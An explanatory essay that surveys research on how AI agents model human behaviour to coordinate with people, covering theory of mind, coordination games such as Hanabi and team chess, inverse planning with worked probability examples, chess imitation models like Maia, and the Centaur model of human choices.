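# Why AI agents that work with people need to model human behaviour

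## What does it mean for an AI agent to model people?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, with some independence, to reach a goal. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents in similar terms and adds that they use tools as needed and adapt as their inputs change. By this definition, self-driving cars and programs that book flights or edit code are all agents.

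Much of what AI agents do depends on people. For example, a driver in the next lane decides whether to let a self-driving car merge, and a programmer decides whether to keep a coding agent's edit. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and human–computer interaction have therefore argued that such agents need a human model, meaning anything in an agent, or in its training, that indicates how a person is likely to act, think or respond. Examples include a formula for the probability that a driver will brake, a stored note that a certain programmer dislikes long comments, and an imitation of a human player that an agent practises with.

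In *Modeling Human Behavior Part II*, half of a survey whose journal version appeared in 2023, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) argue that AI agents will need to interpret human behaviour in its context, understand users' actions, predict their choices, and eventually coordinate what people do themselves with what they delegate to the agent. They therefore consider it "fundamental to equip AI agents with practical models of the human behavior". This is a forecast about future human–AI teams, which they use to motivate the survey and do not test. Whether it is true depends heavily on what "equip" means and what the model is for.

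### Predicting people, and being predictable to them

The argument requires that the agent can predict the person and that the person can understand and predict the agent. These two requirements are easy to confuse. Fuchs and colleagues describe teams in which both sides anticipate each other, but they list tasks only for the agent. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) treat both requirements as equally important and phrase them from the user's point of view as "You understand me" and "I understand you".

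Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to "implement a web scraper", a program that collects data from web pages. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this request to show how much an instruction can leave out. More than one software library can fetch the pages, and the programmer may strongly prefer one, but the only evidence of that preference may be in earlier sessions. An assistant that fails to infer it can deliver working code that the programmer then wants rewritten.

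Even if the assistant guesses the library correctly and the scraper runs, the programmer still has to decide whether to accept the code, and needs some idea of what the assistant will do next time. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) warns that a user with a poor grasp of an agent's limits may give it a job it cannot do. The paper also lists ways an agent can botch a simple bug fix. The agent may overlook an unstated requirement that the code stay compatible with older versions, fail to update the tests, or remove an unrelated function as a side effect.

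A programmer who believes that the assistant only changes the file she names will not check whether it removed a function from another file. The assistant should tell her about the deletion because she holds this mistaken belief. It could report hundreds of true facts about an hour's work, but without some estimate of what she already believes about the assistant, it cannot pick out the one she needs. To be understood, the assistant therefore also needs a model of the person, and a rather different one from the model that predicts her favourite library.

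*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) distinguishes two estimates an agent needs. To help someone, it needs to estimate that person's goals and capabilities. To make sense to them, it needs to estimate what that person thinks the agent's goals and capabilities are. Either estimate can be right while the other is wrong. In Kambhampati's example, a search-and-rescue robot takes a detour because debris blocks the shortest route. The detour is sensible, but it baffles the robot's off-site commander, who still has the old map.

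An agent might not need to model the person it works with if a competent person can follow its work from a display of every change and a written summary. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, with one of two AI tools. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly, showed each edit for approval and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

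The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. Everyone then answered up to twelve questions about what the code they had just submitted contained and how it behaved. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large gap by the usual conventions. A working game was also little evidence that a student understood its code. When Balepur and colleagues added the accuracy of each student's game to their statistical model of comprehension, the share of variation the model explained rose only from 40 to 42 per cent.

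So seeing the edits and summaries was not enough to ensure that students understood the code, but a model of the student might not have been enough either. The chatbot group wrote more of their own code, and they may have learned how it worked by writing it. Students who pasted in their prompts and accepted edits automatically also tended to understand less, which suggests that inattention was at least part of the reason. A direct test would compare two agents that both write the code, only one of which tracks what its user understands.

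### What a human model can consist of

In machine learning, an agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores how well the task is going, and the agent may receive it after every action or only at the end of the task. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward.

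People complicate this picture because what happens next depends on what they do, as well as on physics and the agent, and they may be reacting to the agent. A policy can also describe a person's habits (for example, she brakes nine times in ten at this junction when a car is this close), and the simplest kind of human model is an estimate of that policy.

A more ambitious kind of model gives the agent a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. The phrase comes from animal psychology, where David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have one. In an AI agent, it can simply mean estimating a person's goals or beliefs from what they do, then predicting their behaviour from those estimates. This lets the agent make predictions in situations nobody has recorded. If it guesses that a driver is in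 a hurry, it can predict what the driver will do at an unfamiliar junction, where a table of past braking would be of little use.

The survey sorts human models into four families. Its first part, *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022), covers two of them. Some models are learned from feedback or observation, for instance by copying recorded behaviour or by inferring the reward that would explain it. Others, including theory of mind, represent beliefs. The second part adds models built on cognitive limits, in which people have little time and memory and so settle for an option that is good enough, and models built on uncertainty, which try to capture choices that do not seem to result from rational thought. Cognitive limits matter even for everyday predictions. For example, many people expect tails after a run of heads, so an agent that assumes they reason correctly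 about coins will mispredict their bets.

These families overlap in practice. The theory-of-mind model in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019), a study of human–robot interaction, assumes that a driver is pursuing some reward, then learns that reward from recorded driving. It therefore belongs to both the belief family and the observation family.

### Three versions of the claim

"Agents need to model people" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

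The most demanding version of the claim that agents must model people is that an agent needs an *explicit* human model, a separate component that outputs predictions about the person. A weaker version requires at least an *implicit* model, meaning expectations about people that are built into the agent's learned behaviour, with no component that anyone could query for a prediction. A third version concerns the agent's training more than its design, and requires that the training include realistic human behaviour.

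An agent's model of people can be explicit or implicit, as shown by the designs Swamy and colleagues compare for a robot that shares a road with a human driver. In the "model-free" design, the robot learns its policy directly from trial and error and never predicts the driver's behaviour, so whatever it learns about people stays implicit. In the "black-box" design, it fits a neural network to the driver's behaviour and uses the network's predictions to plan its route. In the theory-of-mind design, it also predicts the driver's behaviour, but it assumes that the driver wants something. The last two designs both contain an explicit model.

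Collins and colleagues come close to the demanding version. Their core proposal is to engineer an agent's understanding of people deliberately, because understanding that merely arises in a system built for other purposes may be brittle. Zhou and colleagues built a coding assistant with this approach. A second agent stores past sessions with the user, distils them into a profile of preferences and working style, and advises the coding agent on request. Using a separate agent keeps a long user history from distracting the one that writes the code. However, Kambhampati argues that explicit modelling changes almost every part of an agent's architecture, from how it estimates the present state of the world to how it chooses an action. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) makes the same point.

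In the simulation that Swamy and colleagues ran, two trucks blocked a robot car, which had to merge left in front of a human driver and could do so well only by getting the driver to make room. The theory-of-mind design learned this from the least data. When the black-box design had only data recorded in advance, more data did not improve it. Having a separate predictor was evidently not enough, and much of the benefit came from assuming that drivers have goals. But the "human" was itself a program, and in this first comparison it chose its actions exactly as the theory-of-mind design assumed. The design still performed surprisingly well when Swamy and colleagues made those assumptions false, in part because its wrong predictions happened to do little harm to a car that planned only a short way ahead. I think one simulated lane change supports little more than the idea that building in assumptions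 about people can reduce the data an agent needs.

A more recent paper, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Researchers wrote three principles of human coordination into the prompts of language models, and the resulting agents outscored agents that had learned by imitating records of people interacting with each other. This suggests that imitation alone may not teach agents the norms people follow. However, an agent can also acquire an implicit model by learning from the consequences of its actions around people.

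The implicit version of the claim is much harder to deny, because any agent that works well with people must in some sense suit the way they behave. But if good teamwork is itself the proof of an implicit model, no experiment could count against the claim. It is worth testing only if it includes a further prediction, for example that the agent will adapt appropriately when it meets a slower or less predictable partner.

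An implicit model can also be a model of the wrong partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) describes a cooking game in which the best plan is for the human player to fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. The human goes for a plate instead. An agent that has only practised with copies of itself still acts as though the onion were coming, and both players end up trying to do the same job.

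The version about training comes from Carroll and colleagues' remedy. They built a model that imitated recorded human players and let an agent practise with it by reinforcement learning. The finished agent had no predictor to consult during play, since everything it had learned about people had gone into its policy. The claim about training can therefore be true when the claim about explicit models is false. Conversely, an engineer can give a car an explicit human model without any recordings of people, by writing down by hand that drivers avoid collisions and like the middle of their lane.

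Agents don't need explicit models of people if agents with no separate predictor work with people as well as agents that have one. Realistic human behaviour in training is also unnecessary if an agent that has never met a person, or seen any record of one, cooperates well with strangers. This second test is hard to run on language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing before they become assistants. That writing is in one sense a record of human behaviour, but most of it is people addressing other people, and relatively little shows how a particular programmer reacts when an assistant has just rewritten her code.

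## Why is skill at the task not enough for working with people?

Agents can beat people at a game without ever having played against a person. Programs trained by *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, have defeated expert players at Go and the video game Dota 2, and unfamiliar human moves did not make them fail. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because the games were competitive, and that the same training tends to produce poor partners in cooperative tasks.

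The argument behind this view has four premises:

1. The result of joint work depends on what the person does as well as on what the agent does.
2. People do not always choose the best action, and they do not choose as a copy of the agent would.
3. The agent's best action therefore depends on what this particular person will do.
4. The person, in turn, acts on what she expects the agent to do.

If all four claims are true, an agent can master a task and still fail when it shares the task with someone. It may plan around a move that the person never makes, or it may predict the person's move correctly and then do something the person misreads. But this conclusion doesn't follow for every task. People's mistakes and habits matter to the agent's choice only if a different action by the person calls for a different action by the agent, and in some tasks it doesn't.

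### A rival's mistake and a partner's mistake

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right. In the competitive game, the person wants the agent's score to be as low as possible. The agent assumes that the person will pick the lowest score available after either move, so it goes right, where it expects to get 3. If the person then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7.

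The other game is a *common-payoff game*, in which all players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because it expects the person to then pick the branch that leads to the best outcome, worth 8. If she picks the other branch, both players get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

An agent that plans for the worst a rival can do is guaranteed a minimum score, and the rival's mistakes can only raise its score. Modelling the rival might win it more points, but it has the guarantee without a model. An agent that plans for an ideal partner has no such guarantee, because the partner's mistakes can only lower its score from the maximum.

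Azaria (2022), in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, argues that people and agents almost never have identical or directly opposed goals. A navigation app, for example, may send a driver down a particular road partly to collect data. But any agent's plan that relies on the person doing her part has the same weakness as the plan in the common-payoff game.

### What a prediction is worth

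An agent can gain by predicting what its partner will do. Suppose it can choose a joint option, which earns 8 points if the person coordinates and 1 if she does not, or a safe option, which always earns 4. If the person coordinates with probability p, the joint option earns 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p points on average. That is more than 4 only if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Now suppose that half of people coordinate 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. An agent that cannot tell them apart has a 50 per cent chance of coordinating on average, so it always takes the joint option and averages 4.5. If it could tell them apart, it would take the joint option with the reliable people, averaging 7.3, and the safe option with everyone else, getting 4, for an overall average of 5.65.

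The extra 1.15 points come entirely from the unreliable half, with whom the agent gets a certain 4 points instead of an expected 1.7. If the two groups instead coordinated 60 and 90 per cent of the time, the joint option would be better with everyone, and the agent would gain nothing by telling them apart. Wrong guesses can also lose the agent points. In the original example, an agent that acts on its guesses must sort people correctly about 59 per cent of the time to match one that always takes the joint option.

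Team chess provides some evidence that the weaker of two players can be the better partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong chess programs with Maia, a program that imitates human players of modest ability. A coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it, and the two could not consult. One of the strong programs looked two turns ahead and allowed for the chance that a weaker player would take some of those turns. Its team took 66.5 per cent of the points against a team that paired Maia with Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. In ordinary chess against Leela, the same program took only 14 per cent.

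Another program scored about 0.5 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team still came out ahead. Weakness alone does not explain this, because Maia did not do well when Hamade and colleagues gave it the stronger partner's role. However, these programs could consult or train with the very model they were partnering, which made their partners much easier to predict than real people.

### Conventions that skill cannot supply

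Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and being good at walking does not help them choose. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) defines a *convention* as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, following the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. An agent could know everything about cars and still be unable to deduce which side Americans drive on.

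Copies of an agent can also develop conventions during self-play, and nothing pushes these towards the ones people use. A clear example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The players try to build five stacks in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points.

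*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that averaged 24.17 points when playing with copies of themselves. When one of them hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner played its newest card more than 80 per cent of the time, whatever that card's colour. Roughly 40 per cent of the information the agents had about their hands came from conventions like this one, rather than from literal hints and counting cards. Carroll and colleagues point out that "no human would immediately understand" the red-or-yellow hint. A person could learn it in a minute if someone explained it, but a new partner gets no explanation.

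People do not take hints literally. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculated how often the cards people played would fail if the players knew only what the hints literally said and which cards were in view. In games between two people, plays actually failed 26 percentage points less often. Some of this gap may not come from conventions, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce one.

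*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) applied the same measure to a series of Hanabi agents, each trained to read more into hints than the last. The most advanced agent averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in the human games. People sometimes hint at one card to get their partner to play another. After colour hints like this, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, compared with 14 for the most advanced agent. So the agent outscored the average pair of people without learning one of their most useful conventions. The human players came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so casual players may rely on them less.

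Language models may have this problem too, even though they have read so much about how people coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. No rule gives the light a meaning. If Bob always guesses, using the light scores better on average than removing the wall only if he reads it correctly more than three-quarters of the time.

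In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning of "on", but used it to mean cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall.

More capable models did not reliably do better. The small model Qwen3-14B removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking relied on the light. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. All the partners were models, so the experiment does not show how well a person would have guessed what the light meant.

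### People act on what they expect of the agent

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed Hanabi games that people had played with one of three AI partners. Two of the partners chose hints by reasoning about intent, and the third, called Outer, did not. Based on the literal information alone, the cards people played had a 38 to 41 per cent chance of failing with all three partners. They actually failed 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer and as little as 14.4 per cent of the time with the others. People seem to have taken similar risks on every partner's hints, but their plays failed much less often when the partner had chosen its hints with their response in mind. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the difference between Outer and the other partners also held when Fukushima and colleagues compared games by the same person.

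People who form better expectations of an AI also seem to perform better with it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) used data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. They scored each person's prompts for signs of theory of mind, such as considering what the model knew. People with higher scores did better with the model but no better alone. This is a correlation, but it suggests that working with an AI takes a skill that solving problems alone does not.

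Inaccurate expectations can make a team do worse than its better member would alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. In one case, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent, but together they were right 69 per cent of the time. The review attributes this to poorly calibrated trust, meaning that people relied on the AI too much or too little.

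People also change what they expect from an agent as they watch it. Azaria imagines a self-driving car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts that someone is about to cross. Pedestrians who notice this may start crossing highways, and children may step forward just to make the car stop. A model fitted to pedestrians who had never encountered such a car would not predict either behaviour.

By 2004, researchers studying human teams had listed four requirements for joint activity and argued that machines would have to meet them too. The participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together, which includes correcting misunderstandings and warning the others before dropping out. They must be able to predict one another. They must be *directable*, meaning that others can redirect them as conditions change. And they must maintain *common ground*, the shared knowledge and assumptions that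 let them interpret each other's signals.

Common ground takes effort to maintain. In one Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander called a member of his staff because he could not tell whether the man had noticed it. An agent that posts an update to a shared screen also cannot tell whether the people it works with have noticed it.

The requirements can also conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's working style becomes harder for the operator to predict, which may make the operator less willing to adapt in return. Not every machine has to meet all the requirements. A dishwasher, for example, does not need common ground with its user, so the comparison with human teams is most convincing for agents that change their plans partway through a job, as colleagues do.

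### Where the argument weakens

Sometimes the agent has one best action whatever the person does. Shih and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same winning one. If only one lever can win, the agent should choose that lever whatever it believes about its partner. The agent needs to know its partner's habits only if two or more levers can win.

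In other tasks, the agent can find its best action by looking at the situation, with hardly any model of the person. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a language model and a person in a maze, where either could reach the target but only one could move each turn. The language model saw the whole map and decided who moved. When the person's route was no shorter, the three models that could reliably solve the maze almost always took the first move. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they gave the person the first move about 80 per cent of the time. They could make this choice by counting steps. But the human players were four of the researchers, and a partner who often took wrong turns would have made the choice harder.

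An agent also has much less to predict when people can tell it what they want. A user can name the software library she wants and correct a coding assistant that uses another. But instructions leave things out, as the request for a web scraper did, and a driver in the next lane has no time to give a self-driving car any.

A completely rigid agent can leave nearly all the coordination to people. Azaria compares such an agent to a train, which cannot stop suddenly, so people have learned to keep off the tracks. He rejects this approach for self-driving cars, because a car that never adapts might hit a child or a driver who has made a mistake. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which introduces a Hanabi benchmark, similarly warns that rigid conventions can be dangerous where people cannot adapt.

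When people have time to adapt to a model, they can make up for many of its shortcomings. Participants in Riedl and Weidmann's data improved by 16 percentage points with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and by 24 with GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann interpret their results as people adapting to models that did not adapt to them.

An agent can also be cautious instead of predicting what people will do. In the invented example, an agent that always takes the safe option earns 4, well short of the 5.65 it would earn by telling people apart. But if the safe option were worth 7, telling people apart would raise the average only to 7.15, which might not justify the effort of building a human model. Hayler and colleagues found that a short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made models consistently remove the wall and collect their 5 points. The same instruction backfired in games where partners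 could have established a convention as they played, because the models kept choosing the safe option.

Greater general ability might also close much of the gap. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams and scored each only on tasks it could solve alone. Scores fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate created a problem, for example by withholding a key fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. More capable models were generally better teammates, although models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points. The teammates were scripted characters and other language models, so these results may not hold for human teammates.

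In 46 per cent of failed runs, the model had already recognised the problem, so misunderstanding a teammate was not always the cause. In negotiations where the goal was the best deal for both sides, the leading models asked about a pushy teammate's needs in 99 per cent of runs, but accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81 per cent. Understanding those needs better would probably not have helped much, since the same models always found the best split when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs.

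## How can an agent predict what a person will do?

An agent can predict what a person will do by working out what she wants and assuming that she will pursue it fairly sensibly. It can also copy the patterns in records of what people did in similar situations. Working out goals takes far less data than copying patterns, but it requires more knowledge of the task.

### Inferring a goal from actions

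To infer a person's goal, an agent starts with a list of goals she might have. For each one, it calculates how likely her actions so far would be if she had that goal, and it favours the goals that make those actions likely. Researchers call this *inverse planning* because the agent works backwards through a model of planning, from the actions to the goal.

The agent cannot assume that people always take the best action. If it did, one step in the wrong direction would rule out a person's true goal for good. The usual remedy is a *noisily rational model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

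P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value measures how good an action is for someone with that goal. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent calculates exp(β × value) for every available action and divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, people choose at random when β is zero and come closer to always choosing the best action as β rises.

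Suppose a cook is in a narrow kitchen with onions at one end and plates at the other, and a robot is trying to predict which she will fetch. Let the value of a step be minus the number of steps she would then have left to reach what she wants. A step towards the onions takes her one step closer to them and one step further from the plates, so a step towards the one she wants is worth 2 more than a step away from it. With β = 1, she steps towards the onions with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, if she wants onions, and with probability 0.12 if she wants plates.

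The robot then combines these numbers using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

Here P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability the robot gave each goal before the cook moved. If the priors are equal, the probability that she wants onions is 0.88 after one step towards them. After two, the robot compares 0.88² with 0.12², and the probability rises to 0.98. If β is only 0.2, a cook who wants onions walks towards them 60 per cent of the time, so the robot learns less from each step. The probability is then 0.60 after one step and 0.69 after two.

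To predict her third step, the robot allows for both goals. With β = 1, she steps towards the onions again with probability 0.982 × 0.881 + 0.018 × 0.119, or about 0.87. The robot is less sure of her next step than of her goal, because even a cook who wants onions sometimes goes the wrong way. With β = 0.2, the probability is only 0.54, barely above chance. The same two steps can therefore justify very different plans depending on β, which the robot's designer may have assumed.

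The prediction also depends on the prior. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the same two formulas but gives nearby goals a higher prior, in inverse proportion to the number of steps needed to reach them. If the onions were two steps away and the plates four, the onions would start with a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.50, and a single step towards them would raise it to 0.94.

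This method can work in a kitchen nobody has ever recorded, if the robot knows the layout and can plan a route through it. Its main weakness is that it considers only the goals on its list. If the cook is heading for a tap beside the onions and the tap is not on the list, the robot will still conclude with 98 per cent confidence that she wants onions. Listing what a programmer might want from a change to her code is much harder than listing what someone might fetch from a small kitchen.

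### Allowing for limited thinking

The noisily rational model has some theoretical support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that it is the *maximum entropy* distribution under certain constraints, which roughly means that it fits some observed facts about behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. *Random-utility models*, which market researchers often use, are another plausible account of imperfect choice. In these models, people always pick the option that seems best to them, but how good each option seems varies from one occasion to the next.

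*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a more serious flaw in the noisily rational formula. In its example, a person in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to it when both are available. In a second maze, the orange star is just as close but the route is harder to work out, and she walks to the blue one instead. The formula depends only on what each action is really worth, which is the same in both mazes, so it cannot explain why she chose differently.

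Their alternative assumes that a person searches for a good plan and stops after a limited number of steps, which they call her *inference budget*. The budget is *latent*, meaning that nobody observes it directly, so the method has to estimate it from what she does:

1. The designer chooses a search procedure that can stop at any point and still give an answer, such as looking one move ahead, then two, then three.
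2. For each possible budget, the method calculates how likely a person with that budget would be to take each action.
3. It compares these probabilities with recorded actions and estimates which budgets are most likely for each person or group. If nobody knows what people want, it can estimate that at the same time.
4. To predict the next action, it averages over the budgets, giving the likelier ones more weight.

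The method only has to run one search to try every budget, because a search that looks 20 moves ahead passes through all the shorter searches on the way.

Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. The budget model predicted the agents' next move 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a noisily rational model. It also recovered their budgets almost perfectly, whereas under the noisily rational model, agents that looked 1 move ahead did not differ significantly from those that looked 20 ahead. But the simulated agents chose their moves exactly as the budget model assumed, so the test confirms that the method can find budgets where they exist but does not show whether people have them.

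With real people, the gains were much smaller. In a language game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the listener would interpret the words. A speaker who reasons this way might call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is even more purple. When Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets to players of different skill, the budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for the noisily rational model. When they fitted budgets to rounds of different difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7 per cent against 83.5. A model that treated every description as literal was right 83.3 per cent of the time.

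In chess, a model that imitated recorded players without searching predicted 42.06 per cent of moves. Adding a search of fixed length raised this to 43.64 per cent, and fitting that length to players' ratings raised it to 44.17 per cent. Another method, which varied how readily the search departed from the imitated moves, reached 43.77 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from including any search.

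The estimated budgets may be more useful than these scores suggest. As one would expect, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available for each move. They could also help an agent decide what to tell someone. If a person looks only a few moves ahead in a maze, a hint at the first junction could get her to the exit she prefers. An agent could not tell this from a list of her probable moves.

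*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models another form of limited thinking, in which people plan with limited resources and update their plans as they go. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds mistakes about the goal itself and slips in carrying out a plan, such as a cook picking up the wrong jar. Each action then has so many possible explanations that the agent can only approximate the probability of each goal.

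### Copying recorded behaviour

*Behaviour cloning* means training a model on records of human play to imitate the players. Given a situation, the model outputs a probability for each possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. The designer does not need a list of goals or a theory of how people think. Carroll and colleagues used this method to imitate human players in the cooking game.

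Chess suits this method because websites hold millions of human games along with the players' ratings. Maia, the imitator that Hamade and colleagues used in their team games, is a neural network of the kind used in strong chess programs, but trained to predict human moves. Maia Chess' *introducing maia* describes nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1999, each trained on 12 million games. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of the time.

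Chess programs built to win were much worse than Maia at predicting people's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports how often each program's top choice matched the player's move. Maia's worst result was 46 per cent, when the version trained on players rated around 1900 predicted the moves of players rated around 1100. That matched the best result of Leela or Stockfish, another very strong chess program, at any level tested. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated near those it was trained on.

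However, nine separate models can make inconsistent predictions, for example that players rated 1300 will find the right move, players rated 1400 will blunder, and players rated 1500 will find the right move. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as input. This model sorts ratings into 11 bands and learns a list of numbers for each, which makes it process the same features of the board differently for different bands (*Playing Dumb*, 2026).

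Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2's predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 per cent of positions, compared with 1 per cent for the original models. This matters to a chess tutor, who needs to know what a slightly better player would do. Average prediction accuracy rose less, from 51.39 per cent for the best original model to 53.25 per cent for Maia-2.

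*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest version, Maia-3, which predicted 57.1 per cent of moves in a test where Maia-2 predicted 52.0 per cent and the previous best system, Allie, 55.9. Tang and colleagues had given Maia-2 only the current position, since in theory that is enough to choose a good move, and they expected earlier moves to matter little. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the previous seven positions improved predictions substantially, which explains part of Maia-3's gain. People pursue plans, and their last few moves are evidence of what they are planning. A model trained by behaviour cloning may therefore learn some goal inference without being given a list of goals.

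An accuracy of 57 per cent is better than it sounds, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so no model could reach 100. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that accuracy does not capture this variability. Suppose 60 per cent of players would castle and 40 per cent would attack. A model that gives those probabilities and a model that gives castling a 99 per cent probability would both predict castling and be right 60 per cent of the time, but a partner relying on the second would see little reason to prepare for the attack.

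Maia does not look ahead, and adding search to the original version made its predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues, however, found that a form of search that gave more weight to moves people tend to play improved their predictions. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Maia-3 propose its 16 most likely moves and Stockfish rate each one. A small network then used the ratings to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The benefit of the ratings was clearest where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it.

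Between 2500 and 2800, the same system reduced Maia-3's prediction error by less than 1 per cent. It had little chance to improve on Maia-3 in that range, because Stockfish rated moves only in the slower games, which made up about 6 per cent of the pool of games above 2500. The small gain therefore doesn't show that calculation matters only to the very best players, and whether it matters to ordinary players is still an open question.

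Carlson also had to make sure the data came from people. Before filtering, between 76 and 98 per cent of the data from players rated above 3000 came from chess programs or accounts the website had flagged for breaking its rules. Behaviour cloning copies whatever is in the records, so without the filter a model meant to imitate elite human players would mostly have imitated computers.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

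Maia can predict only chess moves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build a single model that could predict what people do in any experiment that can be described in words. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

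They then continued training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, a process called *fine-tuning*. They scored it only on the words that recorded a participant's choice, so it learned to predict people's choices and not to write instructions. The training increased the model's parameter count by 0.15 per cent and took about five days on one graphics processor. They called the result Centaur.

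Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured accuracy by *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64 per cent. Llama scored 0.58 (about 56 per cent), and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments scored 0.56 (about 57 per cent). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

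The more interesting tests changed the experiment. Psych-101 includes a task in which people fly spaceships to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur also predicted people well in a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships. It still predicted them well when a game with two options gained a third, while the specialised model typically gave people's choices a probability of 38 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had kept all such problems out of the training data. But both models typically gave those answers a probability of less than 20 per cent.

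Many psychologists were unimpressed by Centaur. "The goal is not prediction," the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025). "The goal is understanding." Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind. This objection matters less to an agent that only needs to predict what its partner will do, but other criticisms concern the predictions themselves.

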